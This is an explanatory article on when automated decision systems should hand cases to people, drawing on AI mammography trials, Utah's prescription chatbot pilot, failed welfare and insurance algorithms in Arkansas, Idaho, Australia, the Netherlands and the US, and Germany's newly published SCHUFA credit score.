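The Lancet published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

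| | With the network | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The network cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin was 20%, which allowed up to about 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women. The interval cancer rate with the network was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the procedure passed. But the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that the network reduced interval cancers. The true effect could still be an 18% increase,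 or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Screening with the network found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), while only 11 fewer women developed an interval cancer (82 against 93). The next screening might have caught some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues think earlier detection explains much of the increase, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and the network didn't find more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

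At least one radiologist read every image in the trial, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman. MASAI is therefore evidence that a network can allocate human attention well, not that it can decide cases by itself. The trial also can't separate the effect of the second reader from the effect of the scores and marks. The researchers wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-scoring images and less prone to false alarms in low-scoring ones. If a score is wrong, this influence becomes automation bias. A possible example is invasive lobular cancer, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists detected fewer of these cancers in the network group (31 against 40). The difference may be due to chance, but when a woman's cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads her images, and the score gives that radiologist reason to expect no cancer.

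MASAI's score also measures the risk of cancer, not the network's uncertainty. A lender that copied the design would assign a second officer to the applicants most likely to default, including those the network was sure about.

### Letting the network decide alone

In a Spanish trial, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, 2026) applied two procedures to the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, the network cleared the low-risk examinations, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3.

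The AI approach also led to more recalls, 5.5% of women compared with 4.8%, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. That is about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found, and the approach failed the trial's non-inferiority test for recalls. The network did not recall anyone itself, so the increase came from the examinations that radiologists read with its support. Every woman also had the standard reading, so no one depended on the network alone.

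Neither trial used the network's uncertainty to choose which cases went to people, but a Dutch study of old images did. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues had a network produce a probability of cancer and a separate measure of its uncertainty. The measure that worked best was entropy, which is also used to grow decision trees. They calculated it from the network's average score for the most suspicious part of the image. The network decided an examination only when its uncertainty was low, and two radiologists decided the rest.

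The researchers set the thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. The network decided 38% of cases. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, with almost the same number of recalls. The network's AUC was 0.96 on the cases it kept and 0.87 on those it passed on, so the thresholds did, to some extent, pick out the cases it classified less accurately.

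The network was still wrong, with high confidence, about a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer. The first radiologist had missed the cancer too, but the second had seen it, and with the hybrid system neither would have looked. The network would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and Verboom suggests that people may prefer a radiologist to review those.

These results show that a model can usefully sort cases for human review without being readable. They don't show that networks are better than trees at escalation, because a tree can't read a mammogram.

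### Turning a score into a hand-over rule

The simplest rule uses two thresholds. The second lender's single cut-off of 25% makes sense if lending to someone who defaults costs three times as much as wrongly refusing someone who would repay. If the probability of default is p, approving costs 3p on average and refusing costs 1 − p.

Suppose an officer's decision costs 0.60, counting both her errors and her time. The lender should escalate when approving and refusing would each cost more than that, which happens when p is between 0.20 and 0.40. At the nurse's score of 0.31, approving her would cost 0.93 and refusing her 0.69, so her case goes to the officer.

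This works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that about 31% of people with a score of 0.31 default. Verboom warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident. An overconfident network might give the nurse a score of 0.17 when 31% of applicants with that score default. She would then fall below the band, and the lender would approve her loan without anyone reviewing it.

A common repair is temperature scaling. The lender converts each score into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divides by a number T, chosen so that the corrected scores match the outcomes of past cases kept out of training. A score of 0.17 has log-odds of about −1.6. With T = 2 this becomes −0.8, which converts back to 0.31 and puts the nurse back in the band. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't correct a network that ranks recent arrivals wrongly. It also makes no difference to a lender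 that escalates the 12% of applicants whose scores are closest to 50%, because the same people are escalated with or without the correction.

Calibration can also fail when the setting changes. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography network alongside normal care at two London screening services. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016. In live use in 2023, the network flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the thresholds, and the network's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The network separated cancers from normal images as well as before (an AUC of 0.98 both times), so the main problem was where to set the thresholds. A lender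 with the same problem could double its officers' workload even if its tests showed no loss of accuracy.

Under a rule like MASAI's, a software update alone can also change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that an older version of one model gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

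Thresholds also ignore which cases the officer judges well, whereas a trained hand-over model takes this into account. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual approach, which gives the network an extra possible output, "defer", alongside "repay" and "default". The rule for escalating a leaf then applies to each case separately, and the network is trained to defer when the officer's advantage is worth more than the cost of asking her. Two applicants might both have a risk of 31%, one because her credit record is abroad and the other because his income is irregular. If officers have judged the first kind of case well and the second badly, the trained model can send them only the first kind.

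The lender also has to choose carefully how much to penalize the system for asking a person. In one of Pugnana and colleagues' tests, with simulated experts who were always right, the systems left every final decision to the expert when the penalty was very small.

### What can't the applicant find out?

The nurse can see from the three-question tree why an officer has her file. With a two-threshold network, she can learn only that her score fell between the thresholds, even if the lender publishes them. A trained hand-over model is harder still to follow, because the decision to escalate depends on patterns in the officers' past work as well as on her own data. Pugnana and colleagues call such systems "typically opaque" about why they defer.

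People whose cases the network doesn't escalate lose more. A loan applicant refused automatically can't tell whether he came close to getting a human review, which fact would have got him one, or whether last month's version of the software would have sent his case to a person. To argue, as Cen and Raghavan propose, that the lender ignored the uncertainty in its prediction, he would first have to find out how the lender measured that uncertainty.

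Women in MASAI lacked the same information. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says the examination proceeds as usual, so a woman can't tell from it whether one radiologist or two will read her images. This probably matters less than in lending, since a radiologist reads the images either way and the woman has no missing document to supply. But Kelly and colleagues found that the English screening service's software requires a reason for each recall, which Google's network doesn't give.

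A lender can reduce the problem without replacing its network. It can tell applicants whether a person made the decision and let them ask for a review. It can also add a readable trigger, such as sending everyone with a credit record under two years to an officer, whatever the network's score. The nurse would then know why she got a review, though the network that decides most other cases would remain opaque.

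### Mixed designs

The readable trigger applies a plain hand-over rule before an opaque model runs. The trees that pass their hardest cases to XGBoost work in a similar way. A person can see which of her answers sent her case to XGBoost, but not why she was then refused. If she needs a reason she can contest, the trigger has to send her case to a human reviewer.

Another approach is to build the network around named concepts, as Pugnana and colleagues do, so that it can pass either a single concept or the final decision to a person. In a test with bird photographs, grass hid part of a sparrow. The network passed five of its 112 concepts to a person, whose answers corrected its prediction of the species even though they weren't perfectly reliable. A lender's network could likewise have an officer check only whether the nurse's contract is permanent. This takes less time than reading the whole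 file, and the nurse learns which fact is in doubt.

On a dataset of animals and vehicles, this network and the people helping it reached 98.4% accuracy when requests for help carried no penalty, compared with 94.7% for an opaque network that could hand over only the final decision. The comparison favours the concept network because it could get more kinds of help. When the penalty was high, its accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the opaque network's 87.8%. The named concepts left out information, such as what distinguishes a deer from a cat, and the penalty was too high for the network to keep getting that information from people.

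*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses named concepts to choose between the network, a person and a combination of the two. This choice depends only on the concepts, and users can see which ones, but the network's own prediction also uses unnamed signals. The paper tests the system with simulated experts, made by adding errors to the correct answers. Real officers' mistakes are less random and may occur on the same cases as the network's.

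A language model could also help write readable rules. It might process the lender's policy manual and the officers' notes, then propose a fourth question for the tree: "Does the applicant have a credit record in another country?" Staff would test the question on past cases before approving it, and the tree would then run without the language model. Nobody would need to know how the model produced the question, because they could judge the question itself.

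Work from 2026 covers parts of this process. The AI agent in the kidney study suggested changes to learned rules, and the language model in Google's best system for tabular data designs columns for an opaque network. Neither project tested whether human approvers catch a bad proposal. Physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors, which suggests that approval shouldn't depend on reading alone. For example, the model might draft a rule that refuses loans to anyone who has worked in the country for less than a year. A reviewer might approve it because it sounds prudent, but a test on past borrowers who had recently arrived and had permanent contracts could show that most of them repaid.

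### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, Utah has let patients renew prescriptions through Doctronic, a chatbot that makes some medical decisions and escalates others. State and federal law don't normally allow this, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

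Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) sets out the rules. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. Human supervision then depends on how many requests the service has already handled for that group of medicines:

- For the first 250 requests, a physician reviews each one before the service sends anything to the pharmacy.
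- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews the renewal afterwards.
- After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

The service received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The rest could include requests that the AI escalated or refused, or that patients abandoned, so these figures don't give a deferral rate. With this few requests, the pilot has tested independent operation very little. A group of medicines needs 1,250 requests to reach the last stage, so at most one group can have reached it.

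Doctronic claims 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, but agreement is a weak test when most requests are routine. If doctors would renew 95 of every 100 prescriptions, a program that renewed all of them would agree with the doctors 95% of the time and miss every patient who needed a different decision. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians are now examining the results for the state.

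*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wants the state to halt the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, said he often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. The state is nevertheless expanding its programme with new pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

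The most serious objection is that the system may lack the data it needs to recognize a risky case. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in JAMA Internal Medicine by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found nothing in the public materials to show that Doctronic can read patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Patients need blood tests to use levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine on the list, safely. A patient whose dose has become too high might answer every question honestly and still get her renewal, because she is unaware of the problem and the chatbot has no test result that would reveal it. A readable trigger would help by sending the request to a clinician, who can order a thyroid test, if the system can't find a recent one.

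## What went wrong when automated systems decided about benefits and care?

Utah's pilot has handled too few requests to show much about automated decisions at scale. Welfare agencies and insurers have automated decisions about far more people, and lawsuits and official inquiries have uncovered how some of those systems failed.

### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas programme ARChoices pays for help at home with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed. It served about 8,800 people whose disabilities were severe enough for a nursing home. Before 2016, a state nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed, up to 48 a week for older people and 56 for younger adults. From January 2016, the nurse still visited and asked more than 280 questions, but a computer program set the hours.

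Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the lawyers who sued the state, describes the new method. The program sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Its instructions were 16 pages long.

The method is called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, and researchers first developed it for nursing homes. Bjorkgren, Fries and Shugarman, in *A RUG-III Case-Mix System for Home Care*, adapted it for people living at home. Their version checks for seven kinds of need in a fixed order, and a person usually belongs to the first category that fits:

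1. At least 120 minutes of therapy a week
2. Intensive treatment, such as a ventilator
3. Conditions such as multiple sclerosis, quadriplegia or severe pressure sores
4. Conditions such as cerebral palsy or pneumonia
5. Poor memory or decision-making
6. Behaviour such as wandering
7. None of these

Most categories then divide people by how much help they need with eating, using the toilet, getting in and out of bed, and moving in bed. Some divide them again by whether they can cook, manage their medicines and use a telephone.

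This method has the form of a decision tree, and the researchers built parts of it with a program that searches for the best splits. CIHI's *Resource Utilization Group III Home Care (RUG-III-HC)*, a Canadian guide to the method, lists seven ranked categories and 23 groups. Arkansas also had 23 groups, so it almost certainly used a version of this tree, with a fixed number of hours at each leaf.

The tree was a weak predictor of one person's needs. In the study's sample of 804 people in Michigan, the tree's groups explained 33.7% of the variation in the cost of care, including unpaid care by relatives. For paid care alone the figure was 26.3%, and it fell to 7.0% without the therapy groups, which people enter because they already receive paid therapy. The study measured the care people received, which may differ from what they needed. Bjorkgren and colleagues had payment systems in mind. An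 agency with hundreds of clients can manage with payments that are right on average, because gains on some clients offset losses on others, but a disabled person whose group gets too few hours has nothing to offset the loss.

*Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes the case of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and whose parents care for him. Arkansas cut his paid hours from 56 a week to 32, although his condition hadn't changed, and his family began to consider a nursing home. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The state had no figures on the size of the cuts. Ledgerwood and six others sued, alleging an average cut of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). Other people gained hours, and officials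 said that merging two older programmes into ARChoices had cleared a waiting list of 554 people.

### A tree that nobody could explain

According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the division that ran the programme and his senior staff testified that they didn't understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in their department who could explain it. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the number of hours for each group. In a federal trial, the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same person.

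The lawsuit also uncovered mistakes in the software. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) reports that the company that installed it had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced hundreds of people's hours. The order of the categories suggests how this could happen. If the program misses a person's cerebral palsy and that person has none of the other listed conditions, they fall from the fourth category to a lower one.

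People could appeal, but hardly anyone won. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in September 2018 that a state legislator said he had seen figures showing that nine of the 281 people who appealed over two years had succeeded. Thomas Nichols, a lawyer with Disability Rights Arkansas, told legislators that people could win only by showing that the state had explained the cut inadequately or that the nurse had recorded an answer wrongly. Some people lost even after doctors and nurses testified that they would probably die without more hours of care. The hearings checked whether the state had applied the tree correctly, not whether the result met the person's needs.

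In May 2018, a state judge ruled that the public notice of the new rule had failed to explain the change from nurses to an algorithm. The Arkansas Department of Human Services therefore had to stop using the tree to set hours until it adopted the rule properly. The judge didn't decide whether the tree gave people the right number of hours.

### Why the nurses didn't get their discretion back

Legal Aid wanted the state to let nurses set the hours again. In June 2018, an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the health programme that funds this care, wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, replied that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that the official had answered a "very short and slanted" letter from the state. He pointed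 out that nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic questionnaire before 2016.

The state tried to bring the tree back through an emergency rule, but the judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Dan Kemp wrote in a dissent that the department hadn't shown it had asked the federal agency about other methods before turning to the emergency rule.

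Stopping the algorithm also did harm, because the state put nothing in its place. By the end of August 2018, 1,869 new people were waiting to be assigned care hours and 2,411 were overdue for a reassessment. A state official said several people had entered institutions while they waited. De Liban knew of two others who had done so because of the original cuts.

In January 2019 the state introduced a different assessment, which also used an algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, calls it less technically complex but says it found 30% of people in the programme ineligible for any care. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit considered the case of three people who lost some or all of their care under this system. They had appealed and asked to keep their care until the hearing, as the law allows, but the state cut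 it anyway, and they went without services for two to three months. The state called this a mistake and restored their care after they sued or their lawyer intervened. The court let the case continue and held that people have a clearly established right to adequate notice of a cut, but the plaintiffs' other allegations had not yet gone to trial.

Readable rules would have solved only part of the problem in Arkansas. If the state had published a clear flowchart and tested the software against it, someone might have noticed the missing diagnoses before the cuts began. But that error affected hundreds of people, while about 4,000 lost hours of care. Most of the cuts probably followed from the rules as written, so a clearer version would have produced the same hours.

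Escalation could have helped more people, and it would have cost little because a nurse was already in the home. The nurse needed the authority to change the group's hours when they clearly didn't fit the person. De Liban said Legal Aid had received no complaints about hours before 2016, which suggests people accepted the nurses' decisions. Nobody seems to have measured whether nurses gave similar hours to people with similar needs, so the case doesn't show that the nurses were more accurate than the tree.

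### The same answers under five sets of rules

Agencies also use rules to decide who can get home care at all. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), a report from the research and advocacy group Upturn, compares the rules of four states and Washington, DC. All five use the same questionnaire of more than 250 questions, but New Jersey's rules use only 12 of the answers and Nebraska's use about 70.

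The researchers applied all five sets of rules to the answers of a real person in Missouri with heart failure, lung disease, diabetes, severe pain and a previous stroke. This person needed some physical help with personal hygiene and dressing the lower body, and needed someone to set things up for bathing, walking and using the toilet.

| Place | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | At least 50 points | 87.5 points, eligible |
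| Nebraska | Fit one of four profiles | Fits one, eligible |
| New Jersey | Fit one of three profiles | Fits none, ineligible |
| Missouri | At least 18 points | 9 points, ineligible |
| Washington, DC | At least 9 points | 7 points, ineligible |

Anyone who reads New Jersey's rules can see why they exclude this person. One profile requires a need for physical help with at least three daily activities, and this person needs it with only two. The other two require both difficulty with everyday decisions and a need for supervision or more help with three activities.

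Osman and colleagues conclude that such rules are tools for controlling budgets, and that no automated version of them is good. The comparison is a single example chosen to show a disagreement, so it doesn't show how often the five places disagree. But it shows that even a perfectly clear rule can depend on a political choice about how much need is enough. More data can't settle that choice, though people can argue about it more easily when they can read the rule.

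When Missouri published a draft of new eligibility rules in 2018, Upturn and a legal aid group estimated that 66% of the people then eligible would no longer qualify. The state revised the draft, and its consultant estimated that a later version would reduce the number of eligible people by 19%. The state introduced the final rules in October 2024 without reporting a test of them, and the person in the example lost their eligibility. Publishing the draft gave critics a chance to find the problem before the rules took effect, which people in Arkansas never had, but it didn't protect everyone.

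Mississippi's rules also include a form of escalation. A person who scores from 45 to 49, just below the threshold of 50, gets a further review. Only people the rules would otherwise refuse get this review, so a reviewer's mistake can't take care away from someone who has already qualified. But the review can't help people whom the points system scores far too low. The person in the Missouri example scored half of what they needed, so a similarly narrow range there would have missed them.

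Clear rules that help some people may exclude others. The National Health Law Program and other groups sued Nebraska in May 2026 over a new assessment system, alleging that its algorithm cuts home care for many people.

### A secret spreadsheet in Idaho

Around 2011, Idaho introduced a formula that set annual care budgets for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, had a budget of $52,000 in 2007 and $28,000 by 2012. The state refused to show people the formula, which it called a trade secret.

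The formula turned out to be in an Excel spreadsheet. Brown and colleagues describe what a lawsuit on behalf of more than 4,000 people revealed about it. The state had started with the records of 3,512 people but found only 733 (about 21%) complete and reliable enough to use. Assessors had to copy figures from about 17 pages of forms onto worksheets, which made errors likely. The state knew it should update the formula every year to reflect current costs but didn't, and it never checked whether the budgets met people's needs.

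Managers in Idaho could raise a person's budget if their "health and safety" required more, but nobody had defined the phrase. Richard Eppink, the lawyer who brought the case, told The Markup that officials who heard appeals would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the formula's result. When an official can't question the result, the formula still determines the outcome of the appeal, even though a person hears it.

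In 2016 a federal court ruled that the system violated the constitutional right to due process, because the formula was so unreliable that its results were arbitrary for many people. The court told the state to explain people's scores to them and make sure they had help with appeals.

Like COMPAS, the formula was opaque because its owner kept it secret. If Idaho had published it with the data, a statistician could have found the problem without a lawsuit. The state also needed better data, because even a public formula built on 733 poorly chosen records would have set many budgets wrongly. An official could have corrected those budgets only with the authority to change them and other evidence of each person's needs.

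### Robodebt's simple, unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic. Benefits in Australia depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. When the tax and benefit records didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefits.

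An invented example with simplified rules shows how this creates a debt. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights he earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. He earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While he was claiming | Income per fortnight | Benefit due per fortnight | Benefit due over 13 fortnights |
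|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A$0 | A$500 | A$6,500 |
| What averaging assumes | A$1,000 | A$50 | A$650 |

He received A$6,500, so the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing. The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year but fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of the year.

The agency then left people to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. Someone who had lost the payslips, or had never seen the letter, could end up with a debt based on the average.

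In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt calculated in this way. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "crude and cruel". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

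The rule's simplicity helped people see what was wrong with it. In 2017, members of a tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The agency didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, but it kept using the method on everyone else. Tech Policy Press describes the same weakness in American home care, where a person can win an appeal but the algorithm doesn't change. A successful appeal protects other people only if someone has a duty to change the rule afterward.

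Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches themselves and could ask employers for details. Keeping that step would have prevented many false debts, because staff would have collected the missing facts. Human review would not have prevented any of these debts if officers had been instructed to average the income. The scheme most needed a lawful rule, and lawyers could have checked the rule before the agency sent any letters.

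The burden shifted in a similar way in Michigan, where a system called MiDAS generated about 48,000 fraud accusations against people who had claimed unemployment insurance. Brown and colleagues cite a state review that found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax administration used a model trained on past applications to estimate which parents were likely to have claimed childcare benefits incorrectly. Officials then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Nominally, this was escalation, since the model selected cases and people decided them.

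But the model flagged people as suspicious, while the loan officer in the earlier examples gets cases that the model can't decide with confidence. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials weren't told why an application had a high score. So they had little reason to doubt the score, and parents couldn't find out why they were under suspicion.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

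The scandal had other causes besides the model. The tax administration also investigated groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and it punished small failures harshly. A parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove a payment of a few hundred euros might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

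With a readable model, officials and auditors could have seen that nationality raised the score, and someone might have objected sooner. Even if they had removed nationality from the model, parents selected another way would still have faced the same repayment demands. Those parents needed a rule that matched the repayment to the error, and a court willing to require one. Human review provided neither, because the officials were applying the harsh rule themselves.

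### nH Predict and the end of nursing care

American insurers have used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* cites reporting that staff enter facts such as a patient's age, living situation and physical abilities. The tool compares the patient with 6 million others in a database and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. Its owner hasn't published how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether a readable model could replace it.

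Families of patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool to end payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary, and that the company or a judge reversed 90% of the refusals that patients appealed. They call this the tool's error rate, but it covers only appealed refusals, and they allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 20 of every 10,000 refused patients appeal and 18 of them win. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 should have received more care. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but others may be too ill to try.

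UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If that report is accurate, staff had very little room to respond to a patient who was recovering slowly, whatever their formal authority.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed some of the families' claims but allowed them to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which promised that clinical staff or doctors would make these decisions. The ruling didn't decide whether the company had done so.

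If the allegations are true, the patients already had the right to a human decision and didn't get one. A readable version of the tool would have let them see why it predicted they would recover in 20 days. To stay in care, they would also have needed a reviewer who could examine their condition and override the prediction without missing a target. The reported success of the few who appealed suggests such a review could have changed many decisions, but it doesn't show how many.

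## What happened when Germany's main credit score became readable?

Germany's largest credit bureau, SCHUFA, has published the formula for its main credit score, whereas Idaho's budget formula stayed secret until a lawsuit exposed it. SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Banks, phone companies, online shops and landlords use its scores to judge whether someone is likely to pay.

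*The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, a law-firm briefing by Huertas, describes how SCHUFA used to calculate scores from about 250 data points and sell separate versions to six industries. Consumers saw a different score that matched none of them. In March 2026 the company introduced a single score from 100 to 999, the sum of points for twelve published criteria. Rulings by the EU's highest court had made the old secrecy hard to defend, and since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has also had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*.

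### Working out a score by hand

The new score is a points table rather than a decision tree. The readable model that matched XGBoost on FICO's data was also a points table. Each of the score's twelve criteria adds its points regardless of the others. Six of the criteria have at least 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 possible values, so a tree that gave the exact score would need at least 768 leaves for those six alone.

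The table is still a good test of readability because, according to SCHUFA, people can calculate their own score "without any statistical expertise". It also has no built-in escalation to a human, so it shows the effect of readability alone.

Suppose the nurse moved to Germany eight months ago. She opened a current account with an overdraft when she arrived and signed one phone contract. She has no credit card or loans. Her neighbour has had the same address, bank and credit card for 20 years, is paying off a mortgage, and hasn't applied for anything recently. Most of the points below come from SCHUFA's pages on each criterion, and the rest come from Jäger's (2026) consumer guide, *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*.

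| Criterion | Possible points | Nurse | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment failures | 100–264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 3 | 69 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 24 (no card) | 81 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 6 | 94 |
| Age of newest flexible credit line | 0–36 | 36 (none) | 36 (none) |
| Applications for accounts and cards, past year | 0–117 | 82 (one) | 117 (none) |
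| Inquiries from outside banking, past year | 0–99 | 99 (one) | 99 (none) |
| Instalment loans taken out, past year | 0–66 | 66 (none) | 66 (none) |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 (none) | 61 (none) |
| Instalment loan record | 0–19 | 9 (none) | 9 (none) |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | 0 | 55 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | **688** | **989** |

Expatica's guide for foreign residents labels scores of 776 and above "outstanding", 709 to 775 "good", 642 to 708 "acceptable" and anything lower "sufficient". The nurse's score is therefore "acceptable" and her neighbour's "outstanding", although neither has ever missed a payment. Their scores differ by 301 points, 211 of which come from how long each has had an address, a bank account and a card.

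She can also work out what would change her score, which the old score gave people no way to do. If she does nothing until her account is a year old, her score will rise to at least 732, or "good". Her application for the account will no longer count, which adds 35 points, and the older account will add 9. If she instead takes out a credit card now to build up a record, her score will fall to 626, which is only "sufficient". Few people would guess that. She loses 38 points for the second application and another 24 because a new card scores zero, less than having no card at all.

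### Is the new score as accurate?

SCHUFA says the new score predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this. Huertas relays the claim without figures. A proper comparison would require calculating both scores for the same people and reporting how well each separated those who later paid from those who didn't. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether going from 250 data points to twelve criteria reduced accuracy.

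According to SCHUFA's published figures, as reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same band, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from "outstanding" to "good". If those shares apply to all 68 million people, about 5.4 million were downgraded. Some of them may have been rated too highly before, so the 8% is not an error rate.

Huertas advises lenders to check whether the twelve criteria are enough or whether they need extra data or models of their own. Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung revealed that SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate mortgage score. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes these as scores that consumers can't see. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism and that companies can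 get additional credit data on request. The mortgage score could mean that twelve criteria predict too little for large loans, or only that people default on mortgages for different reasons. In either case, a home buyer could correctly calculate a readable score of 688, but the lender could use a different score to judge them.

The same is true of most other applicants for now. At launch, about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched, but only eight of SCHUFA's 100 largest customers had. SCHUFA expected about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to switch by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval first, so the old scores can stay in use until the end of 2028. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that the system remains opaque in this respect, because people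 can't know which score a company is using in the meantime.

### What did people complain about?

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, analysed complaints that people brought to local advice centres between March and May 2026. Its report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), draws on detailed accounts of particularly striking cases. These cases show what can go wrong for someone scored by a published formula, but vzbv warns that they can't show how common a problem is.

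Some people had dropped a band or more although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One man said the old system had upgraded him the day before his score fell sharply under the new one. The formula had changed, so his behaviour can't explain the drop. He can use the published table to see why his score is what it is today, but to learn why it fell, he would also need the old formula.

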